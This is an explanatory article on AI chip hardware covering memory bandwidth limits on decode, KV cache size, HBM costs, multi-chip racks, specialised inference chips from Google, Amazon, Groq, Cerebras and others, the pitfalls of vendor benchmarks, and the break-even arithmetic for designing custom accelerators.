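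Newer chips need larger batches to reach full speed because Nvidia has raised arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes the same pattern between the A100 and the H100, the main Hopper chip. The balance point at 8 bits is about 470 operations per byte for the RTX 5090, 560 for the B200 and 910 for Rubin. The gaming card therefore has more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than either data-centre chip, but the data-centre chips are faster at decode because their total bandwidth is higher.

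### What the stored context adds

Sharing works for the weights but not for the stored context. Attention draws on every earlier token in the conversation, and for each of them every layer needs a key, a list of numbers used to compute the relevance score, and a value, a list of numbers holding the content to pass on. Computing these again at every step would waste a great deal of arithmetic, so the chip keeps them in memory as the KV cache. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* gives its size for numbers stored at 16 bits:

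```
bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2
```

Suppose a model with 24 GB of weights has 40 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. Heads are parallel copies of the attention step within a layer. Each token of context then takes up 2 × 40 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 bytes, where the first 2 covers the key and the value, and the last is the two bytes in a 16-bit number. A conversation of 32,000 tokens, roughly a short book, takes up 5.2 GB. For each new token, the chip has to read all 5.2 GB as well as the 24 GB of weights.

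| 24 GB model | RTX 5090 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Limit for one user, no context | 75 tokens/s | 333 tokens/s | 800 tokens/s |
| Limit for one user, 32,000 tokens of context | 61 tokens/s | 274 tokens/s | 657 tokens/s |
| Room for context, all users together | 49,000 tokens | 950,000 tokens | 1.6 million tokens |

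The RTX 5090 has room for only one such conversation. The B200 has room for 29, but each user has a separate KV cache, so the chip reads more data per step as users are added. With eight users, it reads 66 GB per step and can give each of them at most 121 tokens a second. With 29 users, it reads 176 GB and can give each at most 45, for a total of about 1,300 tokens a second. The total would be nearly 9,700 if the chip had to read only the weights. Even with unlimited memory capacity, the total could not exceed about 1,500, which is the bandwidth divided by the size of one user's cache.

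Model designers have reduced the problem by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values. If the example model had 32 key-value heads instead of eight, its cache would be four times as large. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found in tests that long conversations of the kind AI agents produce still strain the memory. Operators have to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and bring it back when the user returns.

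### How GDDR and HBM deliver data

Gaming cards use GDDR memory, separate chips soldered onto the circuit board around the processor. The RTX 5090 has sixteen, each with 32 data wires. The wires are fast, but their number is limited because each one takes up space on the board and needs its own contact under the processor.

HBM, the memory on data-centre GPUs, uses many more wires than the GDDR7 on gaming cards, at lower speeds. The manufacturer thins the memory dies, stacks them on a base die and connects them with thousands of tiny copper columns that run vertically through the silicon. The stack sits a few millimetres or less from the processor, and the short wires between them use less energy for each bit they carry. A stack of HBM4, the latest generation, has 2,048 data wires, 64 times as many as a GDDR7 chip. At the standard 8 gigabits a second, each wire is less than a third as fast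 as one on the RTX 5090, but a single stack delivers about 2 TB/s, more than all sixteen of the card's memory chips together.

Rubin's eight 36 GB memory stacks have 16,384 data wires in total. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry that many, because its copper lines are too wide and too far apart. TSMC solves this with CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). It places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base with much finer wiring than a circuit board, then mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to the board. Nvidia counts 12 chips in each Rubin GPU, which matches eight memory stacks, two processor dies and the two smaller dies that SemiAnalysis describes as handling links to other chips.

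The speed of each wire depends on the memory makers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD's MI450, report claims* relays a report that Nvidia asked them for 10 gigabits a second per wire, more than the HBM4 standard requires. When Rubin launched in January 2026, its announced bandwidth was 22 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Reaching that would take about 10.7 gigabits a second per wire. SemiAnalysis reported that suppliers were struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements, and it expected the first chips to run at about 20 TB/s.

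*Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that Nvidia edited the official specifications in late October. *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, in the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, compared the figures. Memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, or about 9.4 gigabits a second per wire. Nvidia left the arithmetic speed unchanged, so a buyer who looked only at operations per second would not notice any difference. For a 24 GB model, however, the change lowers the single-user limit from about 917 tokens a second to 800.

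### What the memory and packaging cost

Epoch AI estimated what the components of AI chips cost Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. HBM is by far the largest cost, and its share has grown. The range in the last column shows what each component's share would be if its cost were at the low or high end of Epoch AI's estimate and the other costs stayed at their middle values.

| Component | Share, early 2024 | Share, late 2025 | Range, late 2025 |
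|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% | 60–67% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% | 10–16% |
| CoWoS packaging | 19% | 15% | 11–19% |
| Substrate, power delivery and other parts | 15% | 10% | 8–10% |

By late 2025, these designers were spending almost five dollars on HBM for every dollar they spent on processor dies. The HBM share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if several cost estimates were wrong in opposite directions at once, so the ranking of components by cost is more certain than the exact percentages. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The estimates cover only the chip, not servers, networking or cooling.

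A gaming card could not easily absorb these costs. Bernstein, an investment research firm, has warned that HBM4 prices would triple to $53 a gigabyte, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. At that price, 32 GB would cost about $1,700. The RTX 5090's launch price was $1,999, and that also has to cover the die, cooler, board and profits. HBM would also need advanced packaging, and a fault in attaching one stack can ruin a package that already contains an expensive processor.

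HBM can be used in gaming cards. AMD put it on the Radeon R9 Fury X in 2015 and the Radeon VII in 2019, then went back to GDDR for its gaming cards. HBM was cheaper in those years, when AI companies weren't competing for it. It is now scarce, and its price depends on what those companies will pay three manufacturers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Players also gain much less from the extra bandwidth than companies running large language models.

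### Splitting a model across chips

Large models do not fit in the memory of one chip. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 560 GB in Nvidia's 4-bit format, including the scales. Two Rubin chips could hold it, with only about 14 GB left for all users' KV caches. Holding it would take four B200s or 18 RTX 5090s.

One way to divide a model is to give each chip part of every layer. In the first section's example, a layer with four parameters processed two tokens. One chip could hold the top row of parameters, 2 and 1, and compute 7 and 10, while another could hold the bottom row, 3 and 4, and compute 23 and 20. The next layer needs all four results, so the chips have to exchange them before continuing. But each chip has less to read. If two B200s each hold 12 GB of the 24 GB model, they read their halves at the same time, and the limit for one user doubles to 667 tokens a second,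 before counting the time spent on exchanges.

How long the exchanges take depends on the link. The transformer layer in the first section took about 893 billion operations to process 2,048 tokens, with 4,096 numbers for each token. One B200, running at its peak 16-bit speed of 2.25 quadrillion operations a second, would need about 400 microseconds. Two B200s sharing the work would each need about 200 microseconds, plus the time for exchanges. In the usual scheme, they exchange results twice per layer, and each chip sends about 17 megabytes each time.

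NVLink 5 carries 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, so the two exchanges take about 37 microseconds and the layer takes about 240 in total. PCI Express, which RTX 5090s have to use, carries 64 gigabytes a second, so the exchanges would take about 520 microseconds. The pair would then need more than 700 microseconds for the layer, longer than one chip working alone. These figures assume perfect efficiency, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion. A connection fast enough for several accelerators to work on the same layer in this way is called a scale-up link.

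During decode the chips work on one token per user at a time, so they send each other only a few kilobytes in each exchange, and the delay before the data arrives matters more than the bandwidth. A model with 40 layers needs 80 exchanges per token. If each took 10 microseconds, they would add 0.8 milliseconds to the 1.5 milliseconds that two B200s need to read their halves of the 24 GB model.

Owners of gaming cards can also give each card a set of whole layers, so that data crosses the slow link only when one card passes its results to the next. This makes room for a larger model, but the cards take turns on each token, so a single user gets no more speed than one card's memory allows.

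Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which needs more memory capacity relative to bandwidth than a dense model, where every token uses all the parameters. Each layer contains many blocks of parameters, and the model picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, uses about 32 billion of them per token. At 4 bits, the chips have to hold 560 GB but read only about 18 GB of weights for each token. However, different users' tokens often need different blocks, so tokens processed in the same batch share fewer reads than they would in a dense model. The blocks are also spread over many chips, and each token's data has to travel to the right chip and back, so slow links can delay the output.

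### From a card to a rack

Nvidia has been connecting more chips with NVLink and selling them together. Its DGX B200 server contains eight GPUs, while the GB200 NVL72, from the same Blackwell generation, connects 72 in one rack. Nvidia lists the rack's total HBM capacity as 13.4 TB and its total memory bandwidth as 576 TB/s. Switch chips in the rack let any GPU send data to any other over NVLink. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes the 72 GPUs of the newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as behaving like a single accelerator.

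That rack also holds 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs and 20.7 TB of HBM4 with a bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s. Its NVLink connections carry 216 TB/s, or 3 TB/s per GPU. Nvidia had originally announced 3.6 TB/s per GPU and lowered the figure when it cut the memory bandwidth. Each GPU's connection to the network between racks carries only 0.45 TB/s, so engineers try to keep the most frequent exchanges of data inside one rack. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) dates the first volume shipments to August 2026 and describes the systems as live but scarce at Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe and Google Cloud.

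The chip is now only one part of what a large buyer pays for. Bernstein expects a Vera Rubin rack to cost $9.1 million. At its forecast price for HBM4, the memory on the 72 GPUs would account for about $1.1 million of that. The CPUs also have large amounts of ordinary memory. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* puts the two kinds together at about 29% of the rack's component cost, compared with a preferred level of about 20%. Nvidia has reportedly responded by halving the CPU memory, from about 54 TB to 28 TB, and leaving the HBM unchanged, though its product page still lists "up to 54 TB".

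Nvidia also sells Rubin in smaller units. The HGX Rubin NVL8 has eight GPUs, and a version for scientific computing has four. PCWPlus reports that the October revision cut memory bandwidth most in the eight-GPU system, by 26%, from 176 to 130 TB/s. That leaves each GPU with about 16 TB/s, compared with 19.2 TB/s in the rack.

As memory and links between chips have become more important, operations per second have become a worse guide to how much AI work the world's chips can do. Epoch AI now publishes an index of inference performance that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to its *AI chips* page, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by that index, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times.

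## Chips built for training and chips built for inference

Until recently, Google and Nvidia each relied on one flagship design to train models, read prompts and write answers. In April 2026 Google announced one chip for training and another for inference. Nvidia has launched an accelerator that works alongside its Rubin GPUs and handles only part of decode, the stage that writes answers. Each kind of work leaves a different part of a shared design idle, and both companies now sell enough chips to make specialised designs worthwhile.

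### What each kind of work needs

Training needs fast arithmetic and high-bandwidth links. Developers commonly give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of text. After every step, the groups average the adjustments they have calculated for the parameters. For the 24-billion-parameter model in the previous section, each copy produces 48 GB of adjustments at 16 bits each. If each copy fits on one chip, a common averaging method has every chip send about 96 GB, which takes about a tenth of a second over NVLink 5 and nearly two seconds over a 400-gigabit network card. Compared with those times, a delay of a few microseconds before the data arrives hardly matters.

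Latency between chips matters a great deal in decode, where chips exchange a few kilobytes dozens of times per token. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) argue that chip designers have put most of their effort into arithmetic speed, the resource decode needs least. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Prefill can use the extra arithmetic because it resembles training, but decode cannot.

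| Work | Main limits | Typical exchange between chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training | arithmetic, link bandwidth | gigabytes per step |
| Prefill | arithmetic | megabytes per layer |
| Decode | memory bandwidth, link delay | kilobytes per layer |

Reasoning models have made decode a bigger problem because they write a long chain of intermediate text before the answer, and each token takes a separate decode step. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language model inference. Earlier inference versions of these chips were training chips with less memory or fewer arithmetic units.

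### Splitting prefill from decode

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share a chip. Suppose a B200 is running the 24-billion-parameter model and a new user sends a 32,000-token prompt. Reading the prompt takes at least 1.5 quadrillion operations, at 48 billion per token, or a third of a second at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. In that time the chip could have generated more than 100 tokens for an existing user. Software can cut the prompt into pieces and run decode steps between them, which shortens the pauses for existing users but makes the new user wait longer.

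The B200 also wastes its expensive memory during prefill. It reads the 24 GB of weights only once to process the whole prompt, and that read takes 3 of the 340 milliseconds. An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate chips, called disaggregation, can use cheaper memory for prefill and avoid the interruptions, but the prefill chip then has to send the KV cache to the decode chip.

The B200 takes about 10.7 microseconds to do the arithmetic for each prompt token, which adds 163,840 bytes to the cache. A link therefore has to carry about 15 gigabytes a second to keep up with one prefill chip, and a 400-gigabit network card can carry 50. Rubin does the arithmetic nearly four times as fast, which raises the requirement to about 60 gigabytes a second. If the model also had 32 key-value heads instead of eight, Rubin would need 240 gigabytes a second. With a slower link, the prefill chip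 has to wait for its output to be sent, and the operator loses part of the benefit of the split.

Long conversations can cancel the gain from using a separate prefill chip. An AI agent that writes code repeatedly sends the model the same history with a little added. If it adds 500 tokens to a history of 32,000, the new arithmetic takes the B200 about 5 milliseconds. When only the decode chip holds the history, sending its 5.2 GB to a prefill chip over the network card takes about 105 milliseconds, about 20 times as long. Doing the small prefill on the decode chip is quicker. SemiAnalysis describes software that, for this reason, routes each conversation to the machine that already holds its history.

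*Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable*, a December 2026 article by Nexithon Technologies, reports measurements of TaiChi, a serving system described in a paper for the SC 2026 supercomputing conference. The paper measures goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every speed target. Processing prompts and generating output on the same chips gave higher goodput when users needed the first token quickly but could tolerate slow output after that. Using separate chips for the two steps was better when the first token could take longer but later output had to be fast. When both targets were moderately strict, TaiChi combined the two arrangements and achieved up to 40% more goodput than the better of them.

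In the other test, which concerned the stored history, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius kept 512 coding sessions active at once on a server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, for eight hours per configuration. With only HBM to hold the caches, 60% of the prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the session. Adding shared solid-state storage for old caches multiplied output per GPU-hour by 3.7. WEKA sells such storage, so it had an incentive to pick a workload that needs it, but coding agents do reuse their history heavily.

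### Google's TPU and the systolic array

Google began using its first TPU in 2015 and described it in a 2017 paper. The chip did its matrix multiplication in a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one parameter and pass numbers to their neighbours on every clock cycle. The example from the first section, with the parameters 2, 1, 3 and 4, needs four cells:

```
first numbers  →  [2] → [3]
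                   ↓     ↓
second numbers →  [1] → [4]
                   ↓     ↓
                results results
```

The first token consists of the numbers 1 and 5, and the second consists of 4 and 2. The first number of each token enters the top row, and the second number enters the bottom row one cycle later. Inputs move right and running totals move down.

| Cycle | Cell holding 2 | Cell holding 1 | Cell holding 3 | Cell holding 4 | Results |
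|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×1 = 2 | | | | |
| 2 | 2×4 = 8 | 2 + 1×5 = 7 | 3×1 = 3 | | 7 |
| 3 | | 8 + 1×2 = 10 | 3×4 = 12 | 3 + 4×5 = 23 | 10 and 23 |
| 4 | | | | 12 + 4×2 = 20 | 20 |

A systolic array reads each input from memory once and uses it in every cell of a row. It passes running totals directly from cell to cell instead of writing them back to storage. Fetching and storing numbers can take more energy and space than multiplying them, so this design fits more multipliers into the same area and power budget than one that fetches every operand separately.

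The disadvantage is the time numbers take to cross the grid. Multiplying T tokens in an array of n by n cells takes T + 2n − 2 cycles, and each cell works for T of them. In a 256 by 256 array, the cells are busy 80% of the time with 2,048 tokens but only 0.2% of the time with one. Software can recover part of the loss by starting the next multiplication before the last has left the array, but large arrays still suit training and prefill much better than decode for a few users.

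The first TPU had 65,536 cells running at 700 million cycles a second, for a peak of 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that it had 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU in tests. Google ran those tests itself, on the kinds of network it used before language models became dominant. The chip could only run networks that had already been trained, and its memory delivered just 34 gigabytes a second. Google's engineers calculated that the memory of a GPU of the time would have tripled the speed it achieved, so memory was already the limit for inference in 2017.

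Later TPUs also trained models, and most generations used one main design for both jobs. In April 2026, Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes this as the first time Google has shipped two distinct TPU designs, but Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026) points to an earlier pair, the large v5p and smaller v5e of the fifth generation.

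In the eighth generation, the two versions differ in more than size. By Google's figures, the 8t peaks at 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and has 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The 8i peaks at 10.1 quadrillion operations a second but has 8.6 TB/s of bandwidth and three times as much on-chip memory. It therefore has about 65% more bandwidth per operation.

The chips also use different networks. Training requires huge exchanges of data, so up to 9,600 TPU 8t chips work together in one group. Google had long connected TPUs in a 3D torus, where each chip links to six neighbours and the edges wrap around. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message may need to cross 16 links. To reduce delay in decode, the 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, which Google says cuts the longest route to seven links. ServeTheHome's (2026) report on Google's Hot Chips presentation gives mixture-of-experts models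 as one reason for the split, because they require much more communication between chips than earlier models, and faster arithmetic does not speed that up.

Using separate chips for training and inference reduces flexibility. A TPU 8i can't replace an 8t in a large training run without giving up the network built for such runs, so Google has to predict how much of each kind of work it will have.

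### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon has moved in the other direction. It released Inferentia for inference in 2019 and Trainium for training in 2020, but it now promotes Trainium for both. Peake groups Trainium with the TPU as a systolic design. Trainium uses several smaller arrays instead of the first TPU's single large one, so numbers cross each array sooner. Neuron Science's *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI* cites Trainium as an example of a company designing the chip, the compiler and the links between chips together.

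Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025, does 2.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as a Blackwell GPU. It has 144 GB of HBM3e and 4.9 TB/s of bandwidth, so its balance point is about 510 operations per byte, close to the B200's 560. Amazon makes up for the slower chips by connecting more of them. Its largest Trainium3 system links 144 chips and has 20.7 TB of memory and about 706 TB/s of total bandwidth. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs has the same amount of memory and 576 TB/s of bandwidth.

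A single Trainium3 can generate at most about 204 tokens a second for one user of the 24 GB model, compared with 333 on a B200. Splitting the model over several chips raises the limit, but the chips then have to exchange more data. Developers also have to switch from CUDA to Amazon's Neuron software. Amazon has claimed 30 to 40% better price-performance for the earlier Trainium2 than for its own GPU servers, but that comparison depends on the prices Amazon sets for both. Peake reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million Trainium chips, which is stronger evidence that the chips work at scale.

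### Keeping the weights on the chip: Groq and Cerebras

Groq and Cerebras, two American start-ups, dealt with the memory limit by keeping a model's weights in SRAM, memory on the processor die. SRAM is very fast because the data travels a tiny distance, but it usually needs six transistors per bit, while DRAM, the memory in HBM and GDDR, needs one transistor and a capacitor.

The Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), which Nvidia now sells, has 500 MB of SRAM with 150 TB/s of bandwidth. It can read its entire memory 300,000 times a second, compared with 67 times for a Rubin GPU with 288 GB. But it takes 48 LPUs to hold the 24 GB model, and about 1,120 to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, which fits on two Rubin GPUs. Groq's compiler schedules each data movement in advance, so chips do not wait for data that arrives at unpredictable times. However, the software has to map the whole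 model across hundreds of chips before the model can run.

Cerebras leaves the wafer whole instead of cutting it into dies. Its WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm², about 60 times the area of the RTX 5090's die, and holds 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s, according to the technical blog youngju.dev (2026). It does 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, so its balance point is about six operations per byte, compared with about 280 for the B200 at the same precision. Single-user decode does one or two operations per byte, so the WSE-3 can use a far larger share of its arithmetic capacity there than a GPU can. A wafer always has some defects, so Cerebras includes spare cores and routes data around the faulty ones.

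The WSE-3's weakness is still its memory capacity. After loading the 24 GB model, it has room for about 122,000 tokens of context across all its users, an eighth of what a B200 can hold. The weights alone of a trillion-parameter model would fill 13 wafers. Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is not enough. They say SRAM-only designs made sense when the two companies started about a decade ago, but language models outgrew them and both companies later had to add external DRAM.

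That argument applies to running a whole model in SRAM, and buyers have found other uses for these chips. Peake notes that Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI. In March 2026, Amazon and Cerebras announced a service that uses Trainium for prefill and Cerebras systems for decode.

Ma and Patterson prefer to increase memory capacity. One of their proposals is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory found in solid-state drives the way manufacturers stack HBM. They estimate that a stack could hold 512 GB, against 48 GB for the HBM4 stack in their comparison, at the same read bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. Flash takes microseconds to start a read and wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold a model's weights, which stay fixed during inference, but not a KV cache, which changes with every token.

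### Nvidia's licence of Groq's technology

In December 2025 Nvidia obtained a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired members of Groq's team, including its founders, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data Center Racks*. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) puts the value of the deal at $20 billion. The deal also raised questions about competition, since Groq had been one of Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPU three months later, and Techzine assumes Groq had done most of the development before the deal because the turnaround was so short.

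Nvidia sells the LPUs in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX, which holds 256 of them, has 128 GB of SRAM in total, and works with Vera Rubin NVL72. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* says that the GPUs process context and the LPUs handle decode. CRN's account is more precise, because the GPUs also do some of the decoding.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately using a large set of weights. The Rubin GPUs read the prompt and build the KV cache. Then, for each new token, they compute attention and send the feed-forward step to the LPUs, which return the result for the next layer. Attention needs a separate cache for every user, so it runs on the GPUs, which have plenty of memory. Feed-forward weights are the same for every user and don't grow with the conversation, so a fixed number of LPUs can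 hold them.

Nvidia reports that the LPX, now in full production, generated 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model, with 100,000 tokens of context. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark. If that is the speed for one user, each token took about 294 microseconds. Reading 31 GB of weights from the rack's SRAM takes less than one microsecond, so nearly all the time was spent on other work, such as computing attention and moving data between the GPUs and the LPUs.

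Attention needs a lot of memory bandwidth at that length. At the size in the previous section's example, the cache for 100,000 tokens would take up 16 GB, and reading it 3,400 times a second would require about 56 TB/s for one user, the memory bandwidth of three Rubin GPUs. Many models reduce this by looking back over only part of the text in some layers. Nvidia says the result is four times faster than the nearest alternative. The comparison doesn't include cost per token, which matters because the buyer needs an LPX rack as well as the GPU rack. Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI are the first customers.

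Nvidia had earlier planned a specialised chip for prefill, the other half of inference. In September 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU with 128 GB of GDDR7 and no HBM, due at the end of 2026. Prefill barely uses memory bandwidth, so the CPX would have brought the cheaper memory used in gaming cards into AI data centres. It is unclear whether Nvidia will still sell the chip. It now assigns prefill to ordinary Rubin GPUs, and the seven chips it lists for the Vera Rubin platform include the LPU but not the CPX. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* stresses that Nvidia licensed Groq's technology to build whole racks, not to add a single LPU to a server.

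### Chips fixed to one kind of model

Etched, another American start-up, announced a chip called Sohu in June 2024 that runs only transformers. GPUs use part of their area for circuits that let programmers run almost any calculation. Etched replaces much of that circuitry with more matrix units, arranged for the sequence of steps in a transformer. If developers abandoned transformers, the chip would be worthless.

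Etched claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process 500,000 tokens a second on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. Those can hardly all be output tokens. Llama 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads each, so the cache for a 2,048-token prompt takes up about 336 MB at 8 bits per number. Reading that cache for each of 500,000 output tokens a second would take 168 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson list a maximum of 1.25 TB/s for a stack of HBM3e, the memory Sohu uses, so eight chips with six stacks each would reach only 60 TB/s. The claimed figure probably includes prompt tokens, which make up most of the tokens in that test. A fixed design can speed up the arithmetic in prefill, but decode would still depend on the same memory that limits a GPU.

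Taalas, a Canadian company, removes that limit by building one model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second for one user on its first chip, which runs a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each new model requires a new version of the chip, and Turing Post asks how stable a model has to be before this makes sense. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so the approach seems better suited to small models that do one job for years.

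### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published the index from the previous section, in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies, the index holds the workload constant, estimates how much of it each chip can handle, and gives the result as a number of GB300s. The GB300 is the Blackwell Ultra GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The workload must stay constant because the number of requests a chip serves at once changes both its total output and the speed each user gets.

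In Epoch AI's model of AI agent workloads, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Part of that gain comes from the rack, since a GPU in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a GPU with the same silicon in an eight-GPU server.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* obtained the growth rates quoted earlier, 4.6 times for agent workloads and 2.6 times for 8-bit operations, by applying the index to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. A change in the mix of chips can produce such a gap. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the world starts with 100 H100s and 40 GB300s. The two groups have the same capacity for 8-bit operations, but the H100s have the inference capacity of only 4 GB300s, so total inference capacity equals that of 44 GB300s. If buyers add 128 GB300s, 8-bit capacity rises to 2.6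 times its starting level, while inference capacity rises from 44 to 172, or 3.9 times its starting level.

The index estimates capacity from a model of the hardware, and its results depend on the workload Epoch AI chose. Tests on real machines can give considerably different results. SemiAnalysis compared the rack with the eight-GPU server on GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion parameters. The rack produced 26% more tokens per chip when each user received 178 tokens a second, but only 3% more at 226. Epoch AI's factor of 1.9 would mean 90% more. At 4-bit precision, GLM 5.3 needs about 420 GB of memory and an eight-GPU server has 2,300 GB, so the model gains little from being spread over 72 GPUs. A larger model should gain more. For buyers running models of this size, the measured figures are a better guide than the index.

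### What vendors' own comparisons leave out

Nvidia's own multiples are larger and vary more. It advertises up to 50 times more throughput per megawatt for the GB300 rack than for its Hopper generation. In a later post, it claims up to 15 times more than an eight-GPU H200 server (also Hopper) on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times more on Kimi K3.

Model size probably accounts for much of the difference between 15 and 80. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up about 900 GB at 4 bits, so it fits into the 1,128 GB of the H200 server. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and takes up about 1,575 GB, so it has to run across at least two servers, joined by links much slower than NVLink. The 80 is a fair result for someone who wants to run Kimi K3, but it is a poor guide to the chips' relative speed on a smaller model.

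Vendors also choose the speed at which they compare systems. Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt than the GB300 rack applies at 160 tokens a second per user. As the required speed approaches an older system's maximum, that system has to serve fewer users, so the ratio can grow without limit.

The consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, the industry's best-known set of tests, and its new Endpoints benchmark shows how much the choice matters. Nexithon Technologies reports the results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, published on 23 November 2026:

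| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Nine in ten users get the first token within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |

The total in the second row is 61 times higher on the same kind of system. An advertisement that quotes only the 48,929 figure leaves out the nine-second wait.

Software improvements also make older comparisons unreliable. According to The Decoder, Nvidia said its GB300 rack ran DeepSeek-R1 2.7 times as fast in the MLPerf Inference v6.0 results as it had six months earlier on the same hardware. A rival twice as fast as the first result would now be behind. Companies can also choose which tests to enter, and only Nvidia submitted results for all the new models and scenarios in that round. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports the first Vera Rubin results and an AMD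 system with 512 MI355X accelerators in the September round.

Independent testers have started to measure conditions closer to real use. Artificial Analysis replays the recorded work of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. It criticises most hardware benchmarks for using requests of fixed length and for switching off optimisations that operators normally use. The University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London released a benchmark in September 2026 that covers Cerebras and Tenstorrent chips as well as Nvidia and AMD GPUs. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) reports that the cheapest chip and the fastest "are rarely the same". The benchmark also counts the time an agent spends waiting for its tools, which a faster accelerator does not shorten because the tools run on ordinary CPUs.

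## When a company gains by designing its own chip

Google, Amazon and OpenAI have each designed accelerators for work they could also run on Nvidia's GPUs. Designing such a chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the first one works, so it makes sense only for a company that will use many of them. The number needed to recover the design cost depends mainly on that cost, the price of each of the company's own chips, the price of the chips it would otherwise buy, and how their speeds compare.

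### The break-even rule

Suppose a company has enough AI work to fill N merchant chips, meaning chips such as Nvidia's that any buyer can order. At a price of P each, they cost N × P. If the company designs its own chip, it pays a fixed cost F for the design and then C for each copy. If r custom chips do the work of one merchant chip, the total is F + N × r × C. That is less than N × P when:

```
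N > F / (P − r × C)
```

The bottom of the fraction is the saving on each merchant chip that the company no longer has to buy.

Suppose F is $1 billion, P is $35,000, C is $12,000 and r is 1.5. Replacing one merchant chip then costs 1.5 × $12,000 = $18,000 and saves $17,000. The company recovers the $1 billion after replacing about 59,000 merchant chips, which takes about 88,000 of its own. If the custom chip is slower and r is 2.5, each replacement costs $30,000 and saves only $5,000, so the break-even volume rises to 200,000 merchant chips, or 500,000 custom ones.

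| Custom chips per merchant chip (r) | Cost of the replacement | Saving | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $12,000 | $23,000 | 43,000 |
| 1.5 | $18,000 | $17,000 | 59,000 |
| 2.0 | $24,000 | $11,000 | 91,000 |
| 2.5 | $30,000 | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| 2.9 | $34,800 | $200 | 5 million |

Just above 2.9, the saving disappears and no volume is large enough to recover the design cost, F. Doubling F only doubles the break-even volume, so designing a slow chip is a worse mistake than overspending on the design.

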